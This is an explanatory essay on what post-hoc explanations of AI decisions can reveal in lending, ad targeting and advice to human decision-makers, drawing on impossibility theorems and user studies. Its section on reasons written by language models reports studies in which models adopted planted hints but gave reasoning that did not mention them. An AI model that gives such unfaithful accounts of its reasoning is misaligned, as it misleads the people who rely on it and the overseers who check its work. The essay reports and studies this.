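If a tree has no depth limit, it can have a tiny box around each person in a sample, with any score in each box. Its scores elsewhere can then be adjusted to keep the applicant's SHAP values the same, so those values don't exclude any list of scores for the sample. A tree with three levels has at most eight end points. Once the people in a sample occupy all eight, there are no other scores to adjust, and the SHAP values begin to exclude some lists.

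We can learn more from the nearest counterfactual than from others because it also covers every smaller change. If the smallest change that would get the applicant approved is an extra £5,000, the lender would refuse her after any smaller change. In practice, software usually can't guarantee that the change it finds is the smallest.

The theorem about SHAP also holds for additive models if the curve for each input can be a tree of any depth, even though SHAP recovers exactly what each input to such a model contributed compared with the average. A SHAP value can therefore be faithful and still uninformative. A customer who sees the table of points from the FICO challenge can look up how a different risk estimate would change her points. A SHAP value gives her the entry for her own estimate but not the range of estimates it covers.

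SHAP also has difficulty with inputs that always move together, such as monthly and yearly income. The most widely used version mixes the applicant's values with other people's, so it runs the model on people who can't exist, such as someone earning £2,000 a month and £60,000 a year. Günther and colleagues give an example with two such inputs in which somebody could change the SHAP values by changing the model's answers for the impossible cases, without changing any real person's score. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that giving each input its own number can't capture even some very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated inputs, and proposes giving a number to the group instead.

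Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them (for anchors, provided that the rules don't overlap). But these results concern only what a person can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether a thousand explanations could make some models very unlikely.

The definition is also easy to meet. An explanation counts as informative if it restricts the model's behaviour in any region, however small, that contains some applicants. Failing such an easy test matters in a dispute over a loan, but an informative explanation may still be of little use. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but "by no means sufficient".

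### Whether the score would go up or down

A narrower question, which matters to anyone seeking recourse, is whether increasing an input would raise or lower the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing at this if the model could be moderately complicated.

If income is a model's only input, income's SHAP value is the whole difference between the applicant's score and the average. An applicant who scores 0.60 when the average is 0.45 gets +0.15, whether earning a little more would raise or lower her score. Two methods can therefore contradict each other and both be right. If earning a little more would lower her score, SHAP gives income a plus sign and the gradient gives it a minus sign.

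With more inputs, the proof works in a similar way. For any SHAP value and any behaviour near the applicant, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both. Suppose somebody invents a rule for detecting from SHAP values that a score is falling. They judge the rule by its sensitivity (how often it detects a fall when there is one) and its specificity (how often it avoids a false alarm), each for the model on which the rule does worst. They show that

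specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that always detects at least 70% of falls must, for some models, raise a false alarm at least 70% of the time. A coin weighted to come up "falling" 70% of the time would do as well.

The two theorems cover different questions and methods. Bilodeau and colleagues consider one stated question about the model's behaviour near the applicant, and their theorem applies to methods whose values add up in the way SHAP's do. Günther and colleagues consider every possible conclusion about other cases, and the methods they cover include gradients, anchors and counterfactuals. They also identify limits on the model that make the explanations informative again.

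They are compatible on gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients can reliably answer questions about small enough changes. In the income example, the slope at £30,000 describes what happens very close to £30,000, but without a limit on how sharply the curve bends, nobody can tell whether "very close" means within £5,000 or within a penny.

### Real models are not arbitrary

Lenders, however, train their models on data rather than choosing them from all possible smooth curves. Training may favour fairly well-behaved models, on which explanations would work much better than in the worst case.

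Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ordinary neural networks trained on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 cases. They moved one input at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range to see how the output changed, then checked whether the explanations had predicted the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment, both on whether to raise or lower an input and on whether the output was sensitive to it.

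The results for LIME and gradients partly supported the reply. On tabular data, they sometimes did much better than guessing, perhaps because the networks had learned fairly simple patterns. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. The networks for tabular data were small, and the researchers warn that nobody can tell in advance whether a method will work on a given task without knowing a good deal about the model.

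So the reply works only if someone establishes a limit on this particular model, such as the depth of its trees or how fast its slope can change. The general observation that real models aren't erratic isn't enough. The person who receives the explanation also has to know the limit, because otherwise she can't rule out more erratic models.

The limit also has to be tight enough to be useful. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a system that combines five models to predict loan defaults. One of the five is itself a sum of 500 decision trees, each with up to eight levels. Rewritten as a single tree, those 500 could need 4,000 levels. That limit on depth allows for 2<sup>4,000</sup> end points, and the argument that SHAP is informative applies only once a sample covers all of them.

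Anyone with access to the model can test it more directly. To find out whether more income would help the applicant, the lender can change her income in the software and run it again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are needed in a harder case, where ten inputs vary together and there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change with the inputs. About 20,000 runs would detect with over 90% probability that changing the inputs by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and would never raise a false alarm. A computer can do this quickly, but the applicant can't do it unless the lender lets her query the model.

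### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can assess a case and also write a paragraph of reasons for its assessment. Günther and colleagues restrict their theorems to tables of data, so faithfulness here is a matter for experiments. The usual experiment plants a cause and checks whether the reasons mention it:

1. The researchers ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with an added cue that has no bearing on the right answer, such as a hint pointing to a wrong option.
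3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the cue probably caused the switch.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue.

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. One of their cues was the position of the correct answer in the worked examples before the question. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which studies bias in automated hiring, cites their work as evidence that written reasoning can rationalise a biased decision without revealing its true cause. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's 2025 study of such models, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reached the conclusion stated in its title.

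In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran the test on three commercial models with 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one condition, they added a line stating that a wrong option was correct.

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
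| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

A model's failure to mention an explicit hint is more worrying than its going along with the hint, which isn't very surprising in a model trained to follow instructions. Suppose a referral letter suggests the wrong diagnosis and a doctor asks a model for a second opinion. If the model adopts the letter's diagnosis but gives only medical reasons for it, the doctor will think she has independent confirmation.

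The researchers counted mentions with software that searches for telltale phrases, so they may have missed some subtle mentions. Being open about the hint didn't make Claude any better at resisting it. The companies have since replaced all three models, so the rates may have changed.

The same study repeated the older test with answer positions. The worked examples always had the correct answer at B, but the models chose B when it was wrong only 1% or 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned the position, and this omission was accurate because the position had made almost no difference. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more robust or that the exam questions were too easy for the position to matter.

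They also tested whether the stated reasons influenced the answers. Each step in a model's reasoning had to quote a passage from the question. The researchers blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the hints provide. A patient may have two symptoms that each point to the same disease, so that removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, just as the toy lender still refused the neighbour when either of his facts was changed.

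How often a model's explanations mention a hint it used depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test with only harmful hints would have made the model's explanations look highly faithful, so no single percentage can sum up how faithful a model's reasons are.

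A model can also give a correct answer with an explanation that doesn't describe how it reached that answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of language models that advise on clinical decisions, found that the reasons given for correct answers were often less faithful than those given for incorrect ones. It compares the models to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will score well in the exam and may write a convincing explanation of the diagnosis, but won't have used that reasoning to reach it. A hospital that checked only a model's accuracy would not learn whether its explanations were faithful.

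In hiring, researchers can measure what influenced a model without relying on the reasons it gives. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) uses made-up candidates with precisely specified qualifications and a stated race, gender and disability status. The researchers compared decisions across many such profiles to calculate how much weight each model gave each fact. The models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. A rejected disabled candidate could compare the reasons she received with these weights, but a general pattern wouldn't prove that her disability decided her own case.

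Lenders may use a language model in a more limited way, to turn the output of an explanation method into readable prose. Pratama and Tseng's system does this by calculating SHAP and LIME values, averaging them, and passing the four most important factors to a small language model, with instructions to write two or three sentences about how they affect the risk. In one case Pratama and Tseng checked, the text described three of the four factors as raising the applicant's risk when the numbers showed they lowered it.

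That is one case, and the language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, was tiny by current standards. A larger one would probably copy plus and minus signs more reliably. Pratama and Tseng also blame the numbers it was given. SHAP and LIME largely agreed on which ten features mattered but not on their order, and income raised the predicted risk for about half the applicants and lowered it for the rest. The mixed signs aren't necessarily a fault, since a low income should raise the risk and a high one should lower it. But they mean that a language model relying on general knowledge about income will often get the direction wrong for a particular person.

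They recommend checking each refusal letter after the language model has written it, by comparing the direction of every stated factor with the SHAP and LIME values. Software could do this, and the check would have caught the three reversed factors. It would not catch errors in the values, because a letter can repeat them correctly and still give the applicant a false account of why the lender refused her.

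## Can the explainer choose which explanation to give?

A lender can mislead an applicant without telling her anything false, because several explanations for refusing a loan may be true and the lender usually chooses which to put in the refusal letter.

How much this matters depends on what the explainer wants. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Engineers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation. A company that makes software for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to use it well. But a bank that has refused a loan knows that the applicant may use its explanation to argue that the refusal was discriminatory, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't support that argument.

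Human experts can face the same temptation, but an expert who advises the same people for years loses their trust if the explanations keep turning out to be wrong. A refused applicant typically gets only one letter, so they can't notice a pattern of wrong explanations.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for its output. With an opaque model, there may only be several accurate measurements of how it behaves, and no fact about which of them is the reason. By contrast, a court can order a witness to tell the truth because there is a fact about what the witness saw.

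### One refusal and four reference points

The SHAP calculation for the toy applicant started from the average score. The lender could instead start from a particular person and replace that person's facts with the applicant's, one at a time.

Suppose the explanation starts from an approved applicant with a stable job and a clean payment record, who scores 0.9. Replacing that applicant's job with the job of the person whose decision is being explained changes nothing, because both have stable jobs. Replacing the payment record in the same way lowers the score to 0.3. The record therefore counts for −0.6 and the job for 0, whichever is replaced first.

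Now suppose it starts from somebody with neither advantage, who scores 0.2. Substituting her job raises the score to 0.3, so the job counts for +0.10. Substituting her record changes nothing, because both of them have missed payments, so the record counts for 0.

| Compared with | Starting score | Stable job | Missed payments | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An approved applicant with both advantages | 0.90 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.30 |
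| The average applicant | 0.45 | +0.10 | −0.25 | 0.30 |
| An applicant with a clean record but no stable job | 0.40 | +0.30 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| An applicant with neither | 0.20 | +0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |

Every row has the same model, applicant and refusal, and divides the difference according to Shapley's rules, but each row answers a different question. The top row explains why the applicant did worse than somebody who got the loan. The bottom row explains why she did slightly better than somebody with neither advantage, which few people who have just been turned down want to know.

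A lender that knew its payment records contained mistakes might prefer the bottom row, which gives her no reason to check her own. In this small example the letter would look odd, since it would list nothing that counted against her, but a lender with dozens of inputs could probably find a comparison that let it blame something uncontroversial.

Bordt and colleagues give a similar example with two groups of people, such as men and women. They explain one person's result twice, first by comparing her with her own group and then by comparing her with everybody. The classifier stays the same, but nearly all the credit moves from one feature to the other. A bank could defend either comparison.

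### Choosing the method, the settings and the model

The reference point is one of four things the lender controls. The lender also picks the explanation method and its settings, and because methods disagree, as described above, this gives it more explanations to choose from.

Counterfactual explanations allow a similar choice. Each person the toy lender refuses has only one counterfactual, but Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 per person on the German credit data.

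The lender also chooses the model, and this choice affects the explanations even if the lender has innocent reasons for it. Two models that make nearly the same decisions can have different explanations. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient for whom they made the same prediction. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a typical person under one model also worked under another.

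An organisation can build a model that gives harmless-looking explanations no matter what the model bases its decisions on. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude that post-hoc explanations can't certify that a model is fair.

These experiments on public datasets show that a lender can choose which explanation to give, but not that any lender has done so. The best-known evidence about what a company actually told people comes from advertising.

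### What Facebook's notices left out

Facebook lets advertisers choose who sees an advert by combining attributes such as age, interests and behaviour. Users could click "Why am I seeing this?" on an advert to read a short explanation. Outsiders couldn't check these explanations, because only Facebook and the advertiser knew which attributes the advertiser had selected.

Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, got round this by becoming advertisers:

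1. They recruited 35 people, mainly through colleagues and family, to install a browser extension that saved every advert they saw on Facebook and the notice that came with it.
2. They bought their own adverts, which were bland invitations to visit Saarbrücken or Nice, and aimed them at these volunteers. To make sure the adverts got through, they typically bid about three times what Facebook suggested.
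3. They compared each notice with the attributes they had selected.

They ran 135 campaigns. Of these, 96 reached at least one volunteer, which produced 254 notices from 14 people.

No notice named more than one of the selected attributes, even when the researchers had required two or three. If the attributes were of the same kind, the notice named the most common one. For an advert aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), it named video games. If the attributes were of different kinds, the notice named whichever came first in this order: demographic facts, interests, being on the advertiser's contact list, and behaviour.

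The most common attribute is usually the least informative. Andreou and colleagues warn that an advertiser could exploit Facebook's rule of showing only that attribute in its notice. The advertiser could add an attribute that almost everybody has, such as using Facebook on a mobile device, to keep a sensitive one out.

There were other gaps:

- The notices didn't mention groups that the advertiser had excluded.
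- When the advertiser used an attribute from a data broker, such as income, the notice named the broker but not the attribute.
- When the advertiser had uploaded a contact list, the notice didn't reveal whether Facebook had matched the user by email address or phone number.

In 65 campaigns the researchers selected no location, but the notices still suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people in the place where the user was. Andreou and colleagues call this misleading but don't think Facebook intended it.

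Fourteen people are enough to show that the notices were incomplete, since a single incomplete notice would prove it. The order of priority is less certain, because the evidence for some combinations comes from only one or two campaigns. The notices also covered only the advertiser's choices, not the auction in which Facebook decides which adverts each person sees.

Unlike the bank, Facebook had a complete and true list of the attributes it could have shown, because the advertiser had picked them from a menu. A law can require such a list more easily than it can require the one true reason behind a neural network's output.

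### Platform explanations under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, requires platforms to give meaningful information with each advert about the main parameters that determined who would see it. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that the law leaves the level of detail unclear. If an advertiser targets men under 30, the platform may have to disclose exactly that, or perhaps only that age and gender mattered. The word "main" also gives the platform some choice about which parameters to disclose.

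One of the analysts looked at his own notices in November 2024. Facebook listed his language, a minimum age, his country and several interests, compared with the single attribute it listed in 2018. LinkedIn listed facts such as the size and growth rate of his employer, but didn't explain how those facts had affected the decision.

The largest platforms must also keep a public archive of adverts. According to *Mapping Compliance* (2025), each entry must include the groups an advertiser excluded as well as those it targeted, so researchers should be able to find what the old notices left out. But the archive doesn't show why an advert reached a particular person.

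Platforms have been slow to comply. TikTok made binding commitments only in December 2025, when it agreed to publish advertisers' targeting criteria and update its archive within 24 hours, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act*. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) examined the files that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube provide to users who ask for a copy of their own data, and found no targeting criteria in any of them.

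The duty doesn't cover all advertising. If a brand pays an influencer directly, the video doesn't count as an advertisement under the Act, because the platform wasn't paid to promote it. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) used TikTok test accounts posing as adults and minors. The minors' accounts received fewer adverts, but these were often undisclosed and closely matched the accounts' assigned interests.

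Explanations of ordinary recommendations can be inaccurate too. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, who compared TikTok's reasons for recommending videos with what their automated account had done. Many of the reasons were incompatible with the account's behaviour.

Meta, Facebook's owner, has moved towards letting AI find the audience for an advert. As it does so, a list of the advertiser's choices explains less about why someone sees the advert, and Facebook's case becomes more like the bank's.

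### Checking explanations from outside

The researchers who studied Facebook and TikTok could compare the explanations with their own actions. Refused applicants can't do that, but they could pool their letters and look for contradictions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how many cases such a group would need.

They treat a local explanation as a simple rule plus the region of similar cases it covers. The toy applicant's anchor was "if the applicant has missed payments, refuse", which covers half of all applicants. Twenty randomly chosen applicants would include about ten with missed payments. If the lender had approved any of those ten, the group would know the rule has exceptions.

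This works because the region is large. In general, the auditor wants to know how many people received a bad explanation:

L<sub>γ</sub> = Pr over x [ Pr over x′ in R<sub>x</sub> ( g<sub>x</sub>(x′) ≠ f(x′) ) ≥ γ ]

Here f is the lender's model, x is a person, R<sub>x</sub> is the region her explanation covers, and g<sub>x</sub> is the explanation's simple rule. The inner probability is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision. L<sub>γ</sub> is the share of all applicants for whom that error is at least some limit γ, such as 10%.

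Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor needs roughly 1/λ cases, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. With many fewer, the estimate of L<sub>γ</sub> will be wrong at least a third of the time for some model and some set of explanations.

That number grows quickly. Suppose each fact about an applicant is an independent yes or no, with both answers equally likely. A region in which ten facts must match contains one applicant in 1,024. If twenty must match, it contains about one in a million. Even a million pooled letters would then include only about one other person to compare her with.

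Making the regions larger may not be possible. The researchers construct a simple dataset of points on three nested spheres. Any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or applies to a region containing at most 3<sup>1−d</sup> of the data, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one case in a billion. The researchers expect similar trouble with photographs, but think people can audit anchors on tables with few columns.

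The framework doesn't cover SHAP, which has no clear region. An explanation that passes the audit may still be untrustworthy, because pooled letters can expose a rule the lender made up but not the lender's choice of the most convenient of several true explanations.

An examiner who can query the model is in a much better position, because she doesn't have to wait for a similar applicant. Four queries would reveal the toy lender's whole model. Bordt and colleagues think an examiner with this much access should ignore the lender's explanations and test its decisions directly, for instance for discrimination, using reference data she chooses herself.

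One way to find a counterfactual explanation is to change an entry in an applicant's file and run the model again. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, but the important point for them is that the examiner designs and runs the tests. The examiner could also give the result to the applicant, who would then have an explanation from someone with no stake in the refusal.

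An examiner with access to the code and training data could also detect tampering. She still couldn't prove that the lender had picked the wrong reference point, or the wrong one of two equally accurate models. She would also need a lot of staff and time to examine a system that a large team had built.

### Testing the remedies on the toy lender

A regulator could fix the method and the reference point, for example by requiring SHAP values measured against approved applicants. The toy applicant would then always get the top row of the table, with −0.6 for her missed payments, which is the comparison she is most likely to want. The choice would be harder for real lenders because approved applicants differ from one another, and Bordt and colleagues see no clear criteria for picking reference data in credit.

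Fixing both would still leave the lender free to choose its model. Take the neighbour who has neither a stable job nor a clean record. Measured against an approved applicant, his missed payments count for −0.4 and his lack of a stable job for −0.3. Now suppose the lender swaps its two middle scores, so that a stable job alone scores 0.4 and a clean record alone scores 0.3:

| | Original scores | Middle scores swapped |
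|---|---|---|
| Decisions for the four combinations | Approve only people with both | Approve only people with both |
| Neighbour's missed payments | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Neighbour's lack of a stable job | −0.3 | −0.4 |

Everybody gets the same decision as before, but the main reason for his refusal has changed from his payments to his job.

Another remedy is to make the lender disclose its settings. The least helpful letter would then have to read, "Compared with an applicant who has no stable job and has missed payments, your job added 0.10 to your score." That is more honest than omitting the comparison, and a careful applicant might wonder why the lender chose it. However, she would still not learn that a clean record would have got her the loan. Disclosure would help an examiner more, because the examiner could repeat the calculation with a different reference point.

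The lender could also show several explanations. If the letter contained the top and bottom rows of the table, including the starting scores, the applicant would learn that somebody with both advantages scores 0.9 and somebody with neither scores 0.2. With her own score of 0.3, she would then know three of the lender's four scores, and the lender could no longer hide the importance of her payment record.

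This remedy works less well for larger models. A lender with a hundred counterfactuals to choose from would still decide which three to print, unless a regulator chose them. Conflicting explanations also confused many of the specialists Krishna and colleagues surveyed, so applicants can't reasonably be expected to resolve them. Günther and colleagues suggest adding a different kind of information, such as how stable the model's output is when the inputs change.

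Bordt and colleagues see no option but to forbid opaque models for decisions where society doesn't want the lender to have any discretion of this kind. If the toy lender published its four-row table, the applicant could make every comparison herself. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested such models in an adversarial setting.

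## Do explanations help people decide when to follow advice?

If explanations improve anyone's decisions, they should improve those of a loan officer who gets advice from software. She is better placed to use them than the applicant she refuses, because she sees many cases, she can often look things up, and the company behind the software usually wants her to use it well.

### Advice with and without an explanation

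In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people abstract picture puzzles, each a pattern with one panel missing. Each person first chose an answer alone. They could change it after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI.

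| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer accounted for the entire accuracy gain of almost 12 points between the top and bottom rows, and the explanation only made people more confident.

Comparing explained advice with no advice overstates the benefit of explanations, because it also counts the benefit of the AI's correct advice. In a fair test, two groups get the same advice, but only one sees the explanation.

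In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled the results of both kinds of comparison from 27 articles. (XAI means explainable AI.) All the tasks had a right and a wrong answer. Haag gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. In two of the experiments described below, one standard deviation was about 12 percentage points, so an effect of 0.5 would mean about six more correct decisions in every hundred.

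| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – in studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| – in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – with feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
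| – with similar past cases as the explanation | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – with counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

On that scale, adding an explanation to the advice led to about one more correct decision in a hundred, and even that may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias on factors such as how the researchers had assigned people to groups and whether they might have reported their results selectively. The studies with the highest risk found the largest benefit. Without them, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. In the 17 studies with the lowest risk, the interval rules out a benefit of more than about two decisions in a hundred.

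Feature attributions were the only type of explanation with a clear benefit, but the differences between types were small and could be due to chance. Haag's studies tested only whether counterfactuals help people do a task with advice, so the result isn't a reason to withhold them from applicants.

A small average effect can also hide large effects in particular settings. Haag found that a few unusual results accounted for most of the variation between studies, and that removing them left the average almost unchanged. Haag suspects that the effect depends heavily on how well the form of the explanation suits the task. The pooled studies mostly used post-hoc methods, so they provide little evidence about readable models.

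### Agreeing more often

An explanation can raise accuracy without helping anybody judge the advice. Take a loan officer who can only approve or refuse. Let a be the share of the software's advice that is right, x the share of right advice she follows, and y the share of wrong advice she overrides. Then

her accuracy = a·x + (1 − a)·y

Now suppose an explanation only makes her more willing to follow advice, so that she follows ten more of every hundred pieces, whether they are right or wrong.

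| | Follows right advice | Overrides wrong advice | Her accuracy if the software is right 80% of the time | Her accuracy if it is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 70% | 50% | 66% | 58% |
| With the explanation | 80% | 40% | 72% | 56% |

With the better software, the explanation raises her score by six points, although she is no better at telling good advice from bad. She would have scored 80% by agreeing every time. With the worse software, the same explanation lowers her score by two points.

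Researchers who study advice therefore distinguish following it from following it at the right times. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed advice at the right times. Seven reported that an intervention, such as an explanation, helped people do this, five reported that one made them worse at it, and six found no clear effect.

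Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier experiments had found a benefit from explanations only where the AI alone did better than both the person alone and the person working with the AI. There, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will look helpful. They therefore ran three sets of tasks with an AI that was about as accurate as their participants. People who received the AI's advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

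*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with used cars. The researchers asked 240 people whether the prices in 16 real adverts were reasonable, and gave them advice from the language model GPT-5.1. They chose the adverts so that the advice was right three times out of four. Half the participants saw only GPT-5.1's overall verdict, while the other half also saw its verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Some people in each half were also given explanations.

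| | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Overall verdict and the two separate ones | 63.1% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points in one half of the experiment and 3.8 in the other. People who got explanations followed correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, against 69.9% without them), but they did not catch more of the wrong advice (37.7%, against 40.0%). All four groups would have scored higher, at 75%, if they had always followed the advice.

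When the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict, people who saw the separate verdicts trusted the overall verdict more. Mishra and colleagues had arranged for the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts matched, so a match did not make the advice more likely to be right. People who saw matching verdicts overrode 25.0% of the wrong advice, while those who saw only the overall verdict on the same kind of advert overrode 37.5%.

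### Richer explanations

People may need more than a sentence or two of explanation to judge advice. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested much fuller explanations. Its 306 participants judged ten loan applications. They made each decision alone, then saw advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time and could change their decision. Some also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and counterfactuals. Others could ask for the same explanations in a chat, either by choosing from fixed questions or by typing freely to a language model.

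| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat with fixed questions | Chat with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Average time on the study | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 52 minutes | 62 minutes |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, but the differences in overreliance are large. People who chatted with the language model spent nearly three times as long on the study as those given no explanation, and they gave up a right answer about nine times out of ten when the AI contradicted it. The features they named as most important also matched the AI's less closely than those named by the other groups given explanations. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people who have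 explored a system overestimate how well they understand it and how good it is.

A language model can also write explanations meant to persuade. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether somebody earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, depending on their group.

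Accuracy was about the same in all four groups, and only the neutral explanation made people follow the AI significantly more often than they did with the prediction alone. The researchers had expected the most persuasive text to do the most damage, but this extreme version seems to have convinced people less. In a further analysis, much of the extra agreement appeared to be with wrong predictions. Even a plain, well-meant explanation from a company may therefore be enough to cause overreliance.

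### Mistakes that people overlook

These experiments mostly used explanations of opaque models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better with a model they can read. Across four experiments, 3,800 people used a simple formula to help them estimate what flats in New York had sold for.

In the first experiment, the formula used either two facts about a flat (its floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some people saw the formula with the weight of each fact, and others saw only its predicted price. Everybody saw the same flats, with the same eight facts and predictions for each, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

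People who could see the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they had understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than other people followed those of the eight-fact model, which they saw as a black box. Following the formula more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because its estimates were generally better than theirs.

The last two flats tested whether people would catch the model's mistakes. They had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the formula could in principle have worked out why, because it raises the price for every bathroom, however unusual the flat. But they corrected these prices less than people who couldn't see it.

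Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people too much to look at. In another experiment, they added a note pointing out that the flats were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. These findings cast doubt on the hope that people with a readable model will catch its errors, but not on Rudin's other reasons for readable models, such as letting an examiner check the rule at leisure. The participants were members of the public who had a dozen flats to price, and an estate agent who used the formula every day might learn where it fails.

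*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. The clinicians got advice from a standard AI model for some cases and from a deliberately biased one for others. One biased model, for example, favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps on the chest X-ray as explanations, which could have revealed that a biased model was relying on the wrong part of the image.

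| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by eleven percentage points, and the heatmaps recovered about two of them, a difference that could easily be chance. LIME's explanations did better in the husky experiment, but the researchers there asked machine learning students how the classifier worked, while the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient.

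### When checking is easier than doing the task

The results look less discouraging when we consider how people could have used each explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they would gain by it. If checking takes as much work as the task itself, many will accept the advice unchecked. An explanation should help when it makes checking easy.

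"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" reports experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI. Finding the exit of a large maze takes a long time, but checking a marked route doesn't. Explanations reduced overreliance, or following the AI when it was wrong, in hard mazes but not in easy ones, where people could find the exit almost as quickly without help. Paying people more for right answers also reduced overreliance.

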